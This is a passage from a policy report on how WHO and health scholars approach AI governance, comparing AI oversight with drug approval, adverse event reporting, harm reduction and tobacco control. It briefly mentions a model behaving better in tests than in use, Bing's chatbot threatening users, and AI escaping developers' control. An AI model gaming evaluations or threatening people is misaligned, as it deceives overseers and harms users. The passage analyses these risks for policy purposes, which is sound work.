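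When a company builds a symptom checker on another firm's model, WHO wants the model's developer to disclose the model's weaknesses, such as how often it produces fabricated information. If the checker is legally a medical device, the companies have to prove that it works as advertised. A hospital that uses it has to warn patients about known errors, and may have to withdraw it. If the checker still injures someone, WHO suggests that courts could presume that a firm's breach of its duties caused the injury, unless the firm shows otherwise. WHO took that idea from a proposed European directive, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025.

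### Precaution without the name

WHO's European office published Martuzzi and Tickner's book on the precautionary principle in 2004, so the idea was familiar within the organisation. But WHO did not use the term in its May 2023 statement on AI or its 2024 recommendations on developing, supplying and using AI models.

The 2024 guidance contains much of the substance of the precautionary approach. Developers and providers "should bear the burden of proof, when required", and nobody should assume that their products are safe, effective or better than what doctors already use. This resembles the rule for new medicines. But the words "when required" make the recommendation much weaker, because national law would decide which products needed proof, and the recommendation would change nothing in a country without such a law.

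WHO also made no recommendation on whether, under the rule, regulators should assess all general-purpose models, only the largest, or only products built for health care. Its experts worried that a test for every model would entrench the biggest companies, which could most easily afford to comply.

This leaves a gap. According to a regulator quoted in the guidance, a chatbot is unlikely to count as a medical device if its maker makes no medical claims for it. WHO proposed two ways to narrow the gap. First, developers that wanted to stay out of health care could block medical questions or attach clear warnings to the answers, and those that did neither would take on specific duties. Second, governments should set standards for products in the "grey zone" between medicine and wellness, and ban those that fell short. This is stricter than anything in the 2023 statement, and it could cover some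 of the companion chatbots that worry Varma.

### From health care to health

The 2024 guidance has a chapter on what general-purpose models could do to society. It cites an investment bank's estimate that the models will eventually eliminate or degrade at least 300 million jobs. It also covers AI's energy and water use and the power of a few companies. Industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. WHO called deepfakes used to abuse women and girls a serious health risk that it should examine further.

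Most of these are determinants of health, and the first two resemble the unemployment and climate arguments that public health specialists make elsewhere. WHO gave them relatively little attention in its recommendations, which mainly concern models used in medicine. But it promised to keep the guidance up to date on the health consequences of AI "beyond health care and medicine".

On 29 January 2026, the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a Dutch university group and WHO collaborating centre, held an online workshop for more than 30 outside experts in AI, mental health, ethics and policy. WHO supported the workshop and published an account of it in March, *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026).

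The experts made three recommendations. Governments, health systems and companies should recognise the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and their response should cover all generative AI products, including those unrelated to mental health. People who assess or monitor AI should study its effects on mental health, including slow ones such as emotional dependence. Developers should design mental health support tools together with specialists and people who have experienced mental illness.

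The British trade publication HTN attributed all three recommendations to WHO in *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026). WHO's own headline credits "experts", and the officials WHO quotes are more guarded. Sameer Pujari, who leads WHO's work on AI, said that investment in understanding AI's effect on mental health had fallen far behind adoption of the technology. He was asking for research money and stopped short of declaring a public health problem. The organisers also described their aim as modest. *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), from Mondai, an AI centre on the Delft campus, mentions "initial guidelines".

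The first recommendation is still important because it would close the gap in medical device law. Many young people confide in general chatbots that nobody designed or tested for emotional support. The experts want governments to respond to how people use a product, whatever its maker says it is for. But "all generative AI" also includes software for editing photographs and writing code, so a health ministry would have to decide where to start. The evidence on long-term effects is also thin, and the participant who asked for "independent investments to test these effects" evidently recognised this. The recommendation is therefore precautionary in the sense of the Rio Declaration, although the published version does not mention the precautionary principle.

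WHO's later statements in 2026 returned to health systems. On 15 July Hans Kluge, its regional director for Europe, told an audience in Lisbon that only 8% of the region's countries (about four of 53) had an AI strategy specifically for health. Nearly two-thirds were already using AI in diagnosis, and half had introduced chatbots for patients, according to *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

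The figure makes Europe look less regulated than it is. A country without an AI strategy for health can still apply medical device law, data protection law and, within the European Union, the AI Act. Kluge's comparison is better evidence that health ministries have not planned for AI than that patients have no legal protection.

On 21 September WHO (2026) announced a report on the ethics of AI-related health research. WHO specialists wrote it, and its recommendations are for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policymakers. It came out in the same month as Jacob Coxon's public warning, but it is about how to review and oversee research.

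### What member states have agreed

By the end of its May 2026 session, the World Health Assembly had not adopted a resolution on AI itself. The Secretariat's work on AI is based on a 2018 resolution on digital health, in which the Assembly told it to provide guidance, promote standards and help countries build expertise.

Governments had a chance to go further in 2026, after some had asked for a discussion of AI rules at the Executive Board, the smaller body that prepares the Assembly's work. The Board's officers and the Director-General combined this request with two others, on precision medicine and digital health systems. The background paper, WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), warned that AI applications had "outpaced regulatory capacity in many settings". It covered only the health sector and asked the Board to do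 no more than note it and offer guidance.

In the February debate, governments disagreed mainly about data. Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over 'Data Sovereignty'* reports that the European Union wanted WHO to lead efforts to align national rules. Cameroon, speaking for African countries, called for rigorous ethical governance. Many poorer countries feared that foreign companies would collect their patients' data, train AI on it and sell those countries the resulting products.

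*Reflections from the 158th WHO Executive Board meeting*, by the campaign coalition Transform Health, called the outcome "lacklustre" and urged governments to pass a resolution on health data in May. By the time the Assembly met, Transform Health (2026) was asking governments to promise one for May 2027. Such a resolution would affect how companies obtain medical data for AI, but not what they do with their models.

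WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed 13 resolutions and more than 20 decisions. At least two of the resolutions discuss AI. One modernises the system for monitoring the side effects of medicines, which dates from 1963 and the thalidomide scandal, and urges countries to use AI to detect problems sooner. The other promotes having specialists read scans remotely, and calls for AI tools that developers have validated and hospitals can use safely. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* describes safeguards in both, such as data protection and clinical oversight. The first resolution does not create a similar system for monitoring harm from chatbots.

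The main professional bodies did not ask for one. The World Health Professions Alliance, which speaks for 47 million doctors, nurses and other professionals, wanted a final say for clinicians over treatment, clear rules on liability and checks for bias, all of which concern AI in care (*WHA79 Individual Statement*, 2026). WHO's regional directors were also cautious about common rules. Boehme said on their behalf that "harmonization must not mean homogenization" (*Intervention by the SEARO Officer-in-Charge during Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). The Assembly's president reported only that the discussions had reaffirmed the need for ethical and inclusive frameworks, according to El.kz's *World Health Assembly concludes with resolutions to safeguard human health*.

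The table shows that the widest proposal had little official authority behind it.

| Date | Who took the position | AI covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | WHO, with 20 experts | AI used for health | Guidance |
| May 2023 | WHO staff | Language models used for health | Public statement |
| January 2024 | WHO, with an expert group | General-purpose models used for health, plus some effects on society | Guidance |
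| March 2026 | Outside experts | All generative AI | Advice that WHO publicised |
| May 2026 | Member states | AI for drug safety and reading scans | Non-binding resolutions |
| July 2026 | WHO's European director | AI in health systems | Speech |
| September 2026 | WHO staff | AI-related health research | Recommendations |

### AGI, loss of control and extinction

WHO has come closest to the extinction debate in its 2024 guidance, where it described other people's proposals without adopting them. It mentioned a ban or moratorium as an "early suggestion" and observed that most governments now preferred to steer AI towards useful ends. Federspiel and colleagues had called for a halt to self-improving AGI eight months earlier, but WHO did not take up that call.

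In its chapter on international rules, WHO also described a proposal to develop the riskiest AI in one highly secure facility and make it illegal to attempt this elsewhere. It noted that some world leaders and technology executives wanted a global framework like the treaties on nuclear weapons. WHO endorsed neither idea, insisting only that rich countries and large companies should not write the rules alone.

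One section of the guidance, "'Dangerous' algorithms that displace the epistemic authority of humans", warns that people will trust plausible but false answers, and that models trained on such answers will fill the internet with more of them. This could damage medicine, but it does not require an AI that acts against anyone's wishes. The eight risks that WHO told developers to address do not include loss of control or extinction.

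WHO's list of properties that governments might require of a model includes "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research that usually means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. WHO did not explain the word. The European Parliament had used it in its June 2023 draft of the AI Act, in a list that also contained predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, in the same order as WHO's list. WHO very probably borrowed the list from that draft.

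### The limits of WHO's authority

The International Court of Justice interpreted WHO's health remit fairly narrowly when it declined to answer the World Health Assembly's question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. The judges accepted that WHO could deal with the weapons' effects on health, but said those effects were the same whether or not using the weapons was lawful, so the question was outside WHO's work. By that reasoning, WHO could count illnesses linked to chatbots or estimate the casualties of an AI-assisted pandemic, but would find it much harder to claim authority over how companies train their models.

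WHO's guidance on AI is not binding, even within health. Tucker, in *Navigating the global politics of artificial intelligence and healthcare*, a discussion paper for the British Academy, classes it as soft law. A related text, ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022), from a group under the UN's telecommunications agency, opens by saying that it is not guidance, a regulatory framework or a policy. The World Health Assembly can also adopt treaties, as it did on tobacco, but a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

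WHO therefore depends on governments to act on its advice and fund its work. The United States, home to the companies with the strongest public AI models, did not attend the 2026 Assembly. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that the United States had not paid its dues, that Argentina had withdrawn, and that worldwide aid for health fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025. Tucker calls the American withdrawals "deeply concerning" because WHO is central to filling gaps in the rules on medical AI.

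WHO promotes AI as well as warning about its risks. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* states WHO's overall goal as helping member states "take AI to the people". WHO has estimated that the world will be short of 10 million health workers by 2030, and it suggested in 2024 that safe and effective models might help fill the gap. It also hosts a network for verifying health records across borders, and it told a UN commission that this network could let countries run AI models on data held in several places.

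Caution and promotion often lead to the same policy. According to Tucker, WHO's European office reported in 2025 that unclear regulation was holding back adoption, so the strategies Kluge wants could both speed up the spread of medical AI and make it safer. Caution and promotion conflict if the safest course is to stop. WHO does not profit from AI as a company does, but staff responsible for spreading a technology are unlikely to be the first to recommend halting its development.

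### Kickbusch's proposal

Ilona Kickbusch, a political scientist who spent much of her career at WHO, argued in the *BMJ* on 7 January 2026 that WHO should have a far larger role. HIFA's *BMJ: AI, planetary health and the role of WHO* (2026), a post on a forum about health information, includes long extracts from her article.

Kickbusch says the determinants of health now lie "predominantly with the planetary crisis and AI development". Both cross borders, and she thinks existing institutions cannot deal with them and no structure holds AI development to account. She therefore suggests that WHO might change its role and constitution so that it protects the conditions that make health possible as well as fighting disease. She compares the result to a "ministry for planetary health".

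As a first step, WHO could set up a taskforce on planetary health and AI. The taskforce would explore a wider mandate, ways to measure success by well-being as well as deaths and economic output, and a rule against harming the Earth or its peoples. Kickbusch also wants health to be a "driver" of AI governance, including in the two bodies the United Nations created to discuss AI and assess the science.

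Her first premise is too strong. AI may become one of the main influences on health, but the Lancet Commission's total for obesity was more than twice its total for AI. The case for a larger role would still hold without AI being the predominant influence, as long as AI harms health in many countries and no other body is responsible for measuring the damage. WHO also has a practical advantage. Tucker notes that, unlike many international bodies, it gives particular groups usable advice on AI, and that people in health care are used to strict rules.

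Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates HIFA, objected beneath the extracts that WHO "cannot be expected to take on these existential challenges". He saw no need to change its purpose, which is to help everyone reach the highest attainable standard of health. He would rather strengthen WHO within a stronger system of international bodies, and have it lead on getting reliable medical knowledge to everyone. HIFA campaigns for that, which gives him a reason to prefer it. He also thinks it would help with the existential threats from AI and climate change. Better health information might protect people from a chatbot's bad medical advice, but it wouldn't help with an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

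His objection about capacity is more persuasive. WHO would have to hire people who understand advanced AI while its budget is shrinking, and AI companies pay them far more than it could. Kickbusch herself expects political, financial and sovereignty barriers. Amending WHO's constitution would need a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members, or about 130 countries. Governments that have not yet agreed on a resolution about health data are very unlikely to agree on an amendment soon.

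The taskforce would not need an amendment. The next chance to widen WHO's work on AI is its digital health strategy for 2028 to 2033, which the Board is due to consider in January 2027 and the Assembly that May. So far the Secretariat has asked governments how the strategy should handle AI alongside health data and information systems, but not about AI's effects on people outside health care settings.

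## Policy proposals borrowed from drug regulation and tobacco control

Many proposals for governing AI include instruments from medicine and public health, such as approval before sale and routine reporting of harm. Lawyers and computer scientists had suggested most of these for AI before doctors began campaigning in 2023. Medicine therefore changed what AI proposals contain, but health professionals had a smaller role in that change than the similarity between the instruments suggests. The instruments also depend on conditions that hold for drugs or cigarettes but often don't hold for AI.

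### Premarket approval and staged trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug tests it on animals, then on people in three phases. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and benefit in people who have the disease. The company then sends the results to a regulator, which decides whether the drug may be sold. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation" because the regulator requires the tests and can veto the product based on the results.

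The regulator's veto gives companies a reason to take the tests seriously. They will run more trials than they would otherwise choose to and follow the regulator's methods closely. Drug makers also earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable one has to keep seeking approval. AI companies don't need such approval in most of their markets. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), large technology firms can often treat fines as a routine business expense.

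Before a trial starts, the company and the regulator agree on an endpoint, the outcome that will count as success. For a cancer drug it might be survival, or a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as shrinking tumours. The regulator then weighs the benefit against the side effects. A drug that made half its users vomit might win approval for pancreatic cancer but not for hay fever.

In December 2023 a British research organisation published a detailed plan for doing something similar with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, draws on interviews with 20 experts. It compares foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. The plan would work roughly as follows:

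1. A developer tells the regulator before it starts a large training run.
2. It documents the training data, the model's abilities and the risks.
3. Outside auditors test the model, possibly with a limited group of users in realistic conditions.
4. The regulator decides whether the developer has shown enough to release it.
5. A company that builds a high-risk product on the model, such as a diagnostic tool, needs a second approval.
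6. After release, companies keep reporting problems, and the regulator can make them restrict or withdraw the model.

The plan's fourth step is hard to apply to a general model, which lacks the defined use and measurable outcome of a heart drug. A hospital could check how often a model's summaries of patients' notes leave out an allergy, and a regulator could set an acceptable rate. But the same model might also screen job applicants, write sermons and help plan a laboratory experiment. No endpoint covers all of these uses, and the developer may not have made any specific claim that a regulator could test.

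The AI Now Institute, which convened experts on drugs and AI to discuss the comparison, concluded that FDA-style review suits finished applications much better than the models underlying them. For the models, it thought compulsory documentation and financial regulators' methods of monitoring systemic risk might be more useful. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts, but they still want foundation models to require approval because a fault in one can spread to every product built on it.

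Requiring approval before release could be useful even if it didn't establish that a model is safe in general. A regulator could test for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and block the release of a model that had them. But this test would be much narrower than drug approval, which also requires evidence that the product is beneficial. The AI Now Institute considers the lack of such a requirement a serious weakness of AI policy, since nobody can weigh risks against benefits that companies have only asserted.

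Even a short list of dangers would be harder to test for than a drug's side effects. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about one in 1,000. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patients. A tester who put 3,000 questions to a model and got no dangerous answers could calculate the same limit. But a service that answered a billion questions a day would give 1,000 dangerous answers daily even if the rate were one in a million. Ruling out that rate would take about three million test questions.

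That calculation is also valid only if the test questions resemble those people will ask later. Patients in a well-run trial resemble future patients, but someone attacking a model looks for questions its testers did not think of. A model may also learn to behave better in tests than in use, which a drug cannot do.

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell describe further differences. A molecule stays the same after approval, but users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but a thief could copy a failed model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it elsewhere. Regulators might therefore need to approve a model before a company trains it instead of before the company sells it. To enforce that, they would have to detect unreported training, which is feasible only as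 long as training takes a conspicuous amount of computing power.

These are reasons to prepare for approval regulation before imposing it, and Carpenter and Ezell do not call it impossible. *Certified Safe* (2024) similarly recommends seriously considering approval regulation for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but only after governments have taken preparatory steps.

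One of the best arguments for starting to regulate AI is that the knowledge regulators need may not appear without them. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised on the AI Now project, has argued that people understood little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers might likewise invest more in understanding their models if they could not sell them otherwise. But the FDA gets about half its budget from fees paid by the companies it oversees, and the cost of trials favours large firms, so a similar system for AI could protect the companies that already lead the market.

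The idea of regulating AI like drugs came from a lawyer, Andrew Tutt, who proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors called for algorithms to go through trials as drugs do. In May 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked the US Senate for a safety review like the FDA's. At the same hearing Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an agency to license the most capable systems. The hearing came a week after the *BMJ Global Health* paper, but the idea was already six years old, and the paper's main proposal was a moratorium.

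Direct citations provide strong evidence that medicine influenced these proposals. The Ada Lovelace Institute counted 43 submissions to a single American government consultation that mentioned the FDA as an inspiration for overseeing AI. Altman's licensing proposal is weaker evidence because the idea could have come from other industries. A well-known 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation listed aviation, banking and electricity generation alongside drug manufacturing as models for a licence.

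### Adverse event reporting

A trial of a few thousand people will usually miss a side effect that harms one in 50,000, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Some of this monitoring is passive surveillance, in which doctors, insurers and manufacturers report suspected harm. The FDA also conducts active surveillance by searching electronic health records for patterns that nobody has reported.

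Analysts cannot tell from reports alone how common a reaction is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, so they compare proportions. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 reports about a new sleeping pill mention fainting, compared with 10 of every 1,000 reports about other drugs. The ratio is four, and analysts commonly treat a ratio above two as a reason to look more closely. A high ratio does not prove that the pill causes fainting, since doctors may prescribe it mostly to frail people.

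An AI regulator could apply the same arithmetic to reports of self-harm among users of different chatbots. The same caution would apply, because a chatbot sold as a companion will probably attract lonelier people.

Stein and Dunlop want companies to disclose incidents throughout the supply chain, including near misses. If an AI system drafted a prescription for ten times the right dose and a pharmacist caught it, the pharmacist's employer would report it even though no one was hurt. They also suggest that teachers, doctors and other professionals might have to report problems, and that an AI ombudsman could take complaints from the public.

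Adverse event reporting suits general models better than premarket approval does, because it doesn't require anyone to define a model's uses in advance. But it still relies on someone noticing the harm. A patient with a rash can show it to a doctor who knows what drugs she takes. The AI Now Institute points out that AI systems are often used by organisations and affect other people. Someone whose application for a flat is rejected may never learn that software was involved, so she wouldn't know to report it.

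It is also hard to know which product caused the harm. Tablets in a batch are all the same, and the batch number is on the packet, but a chatbot may change overnight, and the app in which someone used it may carry a different company's name. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators can pool reports only about products similar enough to compare. Requiring companies to record the exact model version with every report would help a great deal and be fairly cheap.

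Regulators also have less power once a product is on sale. The FDA can still order changes to a label or take a drug off the market, but companies are slow to do the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

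Carpenter and Ezell report that in 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the American president, called for a reporting system for AI with the FDA's as a reference point. This proposal also borrowed directly from medicine, but the idea probably came to AI from aviation first. Computer scientists had opened a public database of AI incidents in 2020, and their main model was aviation, whose investigators have collected reports of crashes and near misses for decades.

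### Harm reduction and public health ethics

Harm reduction means choosing a partial remedy that is available now over an ideal one that may never arrive. For example, a clinic gives clean needles to people who inject heroin without waiting for them to stop. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, apply this approach to the choice between laws and voluntary standards for AI.

Wagner and colleagues favour starting with soft law, meaning standards that organisations can revise quickly but usually cannot enforce, and adding enforcement where possible. They consider a law with clear definitions and real penalties ideal, but AI changes faster than legislatures can act. A narrow legal definition soon goes out of date and could then block useful systems and miss dangerous ones, while a broad definition leaves companies unsure what they may do.

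Their best example of that combination is the Joint Commission, a private body that writes accreditation standards for American hospitals and inspects hospitals against them. Government regulators rely on its decisions. For AI, Wagner and colleagues had proposed in *Science* in 2023 that developers write ethical standards into the licences under which people use their models. Using a model for a forbidden purpose would then break the licence. A quasi-governmental body would hold all the developers' enforcement rights, so that individual developers would not have to decide whether to sue.

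This is an alternative to the halt that Federspiel and colleagues demanded, and it forgoes far fewer benefits. But the comparison with needle exchanges is weaker than it looks. Needle exchanges help people who use drugs and don't involve dealers in setting safety standards, whereas soft law lets the suppliers write them. Wagner and colleagues recognise that enforcement is soft law's weak point, and they want governments to tie the standards to legal incentives, but a company that expected to lose money under a standard would have good reason to keep it weak.

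Harm reduction also depends on being able to learn from failure. If a needle exchange does not work, officials will see infections rise and can try something else. They can do the same with a biased lending algorithm, but not with an AI system that kills everyone. Wagner and colleagues mention existential threats only briefly and concentrate on lesser damage to population health. Their approach suits low and moderate harms.

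They also recommend public health ethics as a guide where the interests of individuals and groups conflict. Traditional medical ethics developed around a doctor treating one patient, so it relies heavily on consent. Consent works less well when a health agency wants to train a model on a million patients' records to spot outbreaks. Asking everyone could take years, and the people who refused might differ from those who agreed. Public health officials are used to this problem, and in its 2017 guidance on disease surveillance, WHO weighs respect for persons against the common good and equity, and requires good governance.

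That reasoning depends on someone accountable to the public using the data for the public's benefit. A health agency can usually meet that condition. A company that wants the same records to improve a commercial chatbot has a much weaker claim to use them without asking.

The same authors think knowledge of the determinants of health could help officials weigh an algorithm's faults. They imagine a choice between two ways of correcting a biased model. The one that removes slightly less bias overall might be better if the remaining bias favoured people who had been worse off, though an engineer who looked only at total bias would choose the other. For example, a referral tool that sent a few too many patients from a poor district to specialists might do more good than one whose errors were spread evenly.

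Harm reduction is the clearest case of health and legal scholars bringing an idea to AI governance themselves, but the soft law it supports was already common. Wagner and colleagues cite a review of 638 soft-law frameworks for AI that found 78 themes, five of them about health and none about public health. The review shows that AI soft law had developed without much help from public health, which mainly supplied a new argument for it. Because the review came out before 2023, it is not evidence of whether the doctors' campaign made a difference.

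### Tobacco control and demands for more evidence

Drug regulators examine a product, whereas tobacco researchers learned to examine the seller as well. Their work led to the idea of the commercial determinants of health, which are the ways companies' products and conduct, including lobbying and research funding, affect health.

*Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues, 2026) describes research based on internal company documents. Lawsuits and whistleblowers have made millions of these documents public, and scholars can search them at the University of California, San Francisco. Tobacco industry documents showed that executives had known for decades that smoking caused cancer. The collection also covers drug, opioid, fossil fuel, food and chemical companies, but not AI companies. The paper reports that companies across these industries shaped the science,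 the regulations and the public's beliefs about their products.

In one case, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a much lower limit on phosphine, a poisonous gas that tobacco companies used to kill insects in stored tobacco. The companies formed a lobbying group, which argued that the proposal did not rest on "sound science" and hired a former EPA scientist to write an article playing down the danger. The EPA dropped the proposal.

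The main international defence against such tactics is Article 5.3 of WHO's tobacco convention, which limits contact between officials and the industry when governments make tobacco policy. Chartres and colleagues want similar rules for other industries and public records of what companies pay researchers. They also want companies to register every study before starting it. Applied to AI, registration would require a developer to announce a safety test in advance, and the developer could not quietly drop the test if the model did badly.

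The comparison between tobacco and technology companies is older than the doctors' campaign. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that large technology firms were influencing universities much as cigarette makers had, by paying for research and academic events. One author was a computer scientist in Toronto and the other was at Harvard Medical School, so the idea came from both computer science and medicine.

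Health researchers came to AI partly through research on social media. In *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities*, Leão (2025) described social media as a commercial determinant of health and listed lobbying and interference in research among the industry's strategies. In July 2026 the *BMJ* published *Artificial intelligence as a new commercial determinant of health*, by Bavli, Lexchin and colleagues. Joel Lexchin, a Canadian doctor, has spent much of his career studying the drug industry.

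Computer scientists made the most developed argument about AI that draws on the history of tobacco. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to politicians and researchers who say that governments should regulate AI only on good evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object to a standard so high that nobody can act, the kind that tobacco and fossil fuel companies encouraged for decades.

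Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess the subject. One is from a doctor who testified on tobacco in 1965, one from a 2024 letter opposing the California bill and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but the similarity is weak evidence about motives, because an honest scientist who thought the evidence was poor would use much the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp.

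Their account of why the evidence is missing is more persuasive. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, which would have helped other researchers. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to describe a product's dangers in writing, because a court might later see the document. If a government relies on companies to volunteer such evidence, it may not get it for a very long time.

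Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation governs how developers work, as a rule on nutrition labels does. Scientific uncertainty can be a fair reason to delay a ban, but it makes a reporting rule more urgent, because the rule would reduce the uncertainty. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

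The distinction between substantive rules and process rules is probably the most useful result of the tobacco comparison, because it applies whether or not AI companies resemble cigarette makers. A developer with nothing to hide loses little by documenting its work. The distinction also separates the earlier proposals. A moratorium is a substantive rule, adverse event reporting is a process rule, and premarket approval combines the two through required tests and a veto. A government could therefore require the tests now and add the veto once it knew how to interpret the results.

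Process rules have a serious limit, though, because they stop nothing by themselves. If AI became dangerous within two years and a legislature took four to turn reports into law, the reports would mainly serve as a historical record. Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistakenly requiring a company to register "practically negligible". That is fair for registration, but a small firm might find a full outside audit expensive.

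In 2025 the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London that has taken money from tobacco companies, attacked the idea of a corporate playbook. It argued that any industry under the same political pressure would probably use similar tactics, and that public health groups use nearly all of them too. This is a good reason not to treat lobbying as proof that a product is dangerous. But health charities that fund smoking studies do not profit from cigarettes, and the documents showed executives concealing what they knew, which most lobbying does not involve.

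In the web essay *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) argues that there are good reasons to think AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did. So far, the public record supports this charge less well than it did for tobacco. Cigarette makers denied a danger that their own scientists had confirmed, whereas the heads of several AI companies signed a public statement that AI might cause extinction. AI companies may still hide smaller problems, and internal documents would be the best way to find out.

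Measuring what companies do is a better use of the comparison. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that companies and other groups cite when they comment on proposed American AI policies. One concern behind the study is information capture, in which an industry gains control of decisions by sending regulators more technical material than they can assess.

Tobacco control also has a simpler aim than AI policy. Nobody needs cigarettes, so a health ministry can refuse to meet cigarette makers and lose very little. AI has medical uses, and much of the knowledge that regulators need is inside the companies. An AI version of Article 5.3 would have to let officials question a developer's engineers while keeping its lobbyists out of the drafting. The International Agency for Research on Cancer already does something similar, letting experts with a financial interest share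 what they know with its panels but not take part in the conclusions.

### Wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking

All these instruments have to deal with two possible mistakes.

| | The technology would do more harm than good | The technology would do more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government allows it | Wrongly allowed: people suffer, as they did from asbestos | Rightly allowed |
| Government blocks it | Rightly blocked, as the United States blocked thalidomide for pregnant women | Wrongly blocked: people go without something that would have helped them |

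If officials know the probability that a technology is harmful, they can work out which mistake to risk. Call that probability *p*, the loss from allowing a harmful technology *L*, and the benefit of a good one *B*. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If the possible loss is nine times the benefit, the government should block the technology when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, a chance above 0.1% is enough. For extinction, the threshold would be far lower. But the formula can't be used when nobody can estimate the chance of harm, and people developed the precautionary principle for that situation.

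Officials have a personal reason to worry more about allowing something harmful than about blocking something useful. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and can go to the newspapers, while people who die because a good drug arrived two years late usually never know it could have saved them. Regulators who want to avoid blame therefore tend to be too cautious, even without a precautionary principle.

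Sunstein objects that every option carries risk, including doing nothing. A government that blocks an AI tool, for example, accepts the risks of going without it. Carpenter and Ezell draw on Sunstein's later work to argue that imagining the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule. They add that anyone who imagines the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it.

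The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* in 2024. The paper argues that the European Union based its AI Act on the precautionary principle, by sorting applications by risk in advance and requiring the riskier ones to pass tests. It says this approach can suit older AI systems with particular purposes but not large language models, which work differently. It favours case-based regulation of specific applications, and warns that precaution can distort priorities, protect established firms and discourage innovation.

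AEI and the AI Now Institute have very different politics, and AI Now wants much stricter oversight, yet both think regulators will find particular uses easier to handle than a general model. Their agreement makes that point more convincing. But regulating applications would not address a model that was dangerous before anyone had built an application on it, for instance because someone had stolen a copy.

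A Swedish trial of breast screening shows what patients might lose if regulators wrongly block an AI tool. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which radiologists used AI. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under standard screening, with no more false alarms. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Earlier results showed that AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

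If those results held elsewhere, a country that screened a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers at screening each year with the software. During a five-year ban, screening would miss about 7,000. The delay would not harm all of those women. In the trial, cancers that appeared between screenings fell by only 12%, from 93 to 82, and that difference could have been chance. Some of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening without harm, and a few might never have caused illness. The trial did not measure deaths, so it is still unknown how many a delay would cause.

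The trial also shows that a government can allow limited use of a tool while researchers test it, rather than banning it or trusting it. Radiologists used AI to read the scans of half the women and remained responsible for the results. This arrangement would have limited the damage if the software had performed badly.

Defenders of precaution have two good replies to these objections. The first is to reserve precaution for irreversible harm on a very large scale. Druzin and colleagues do this by basing their legal argument on the risk of extinction, and leave aside the consumer safety and privacy problems that existing laws address. A hospital that finds a fault in its screening software can switch it off and have radiologists read the scans again, so precaution in this narrow sense would not have delayed the Swedish trial.

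The harm may also be irreversible for the woman whose tumour a radiologist missed, so the limit makes sense only for populations. Even with that limit, the harm from delay has to be weighed. Suppose that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A one-year pause in its development would then lead to a million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion lives at stake, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. But a pause that only postponed the danger by a year would not achieve even that small a reduction. It would have to give researchers time to make AI safer, or governments time to agree on rules.

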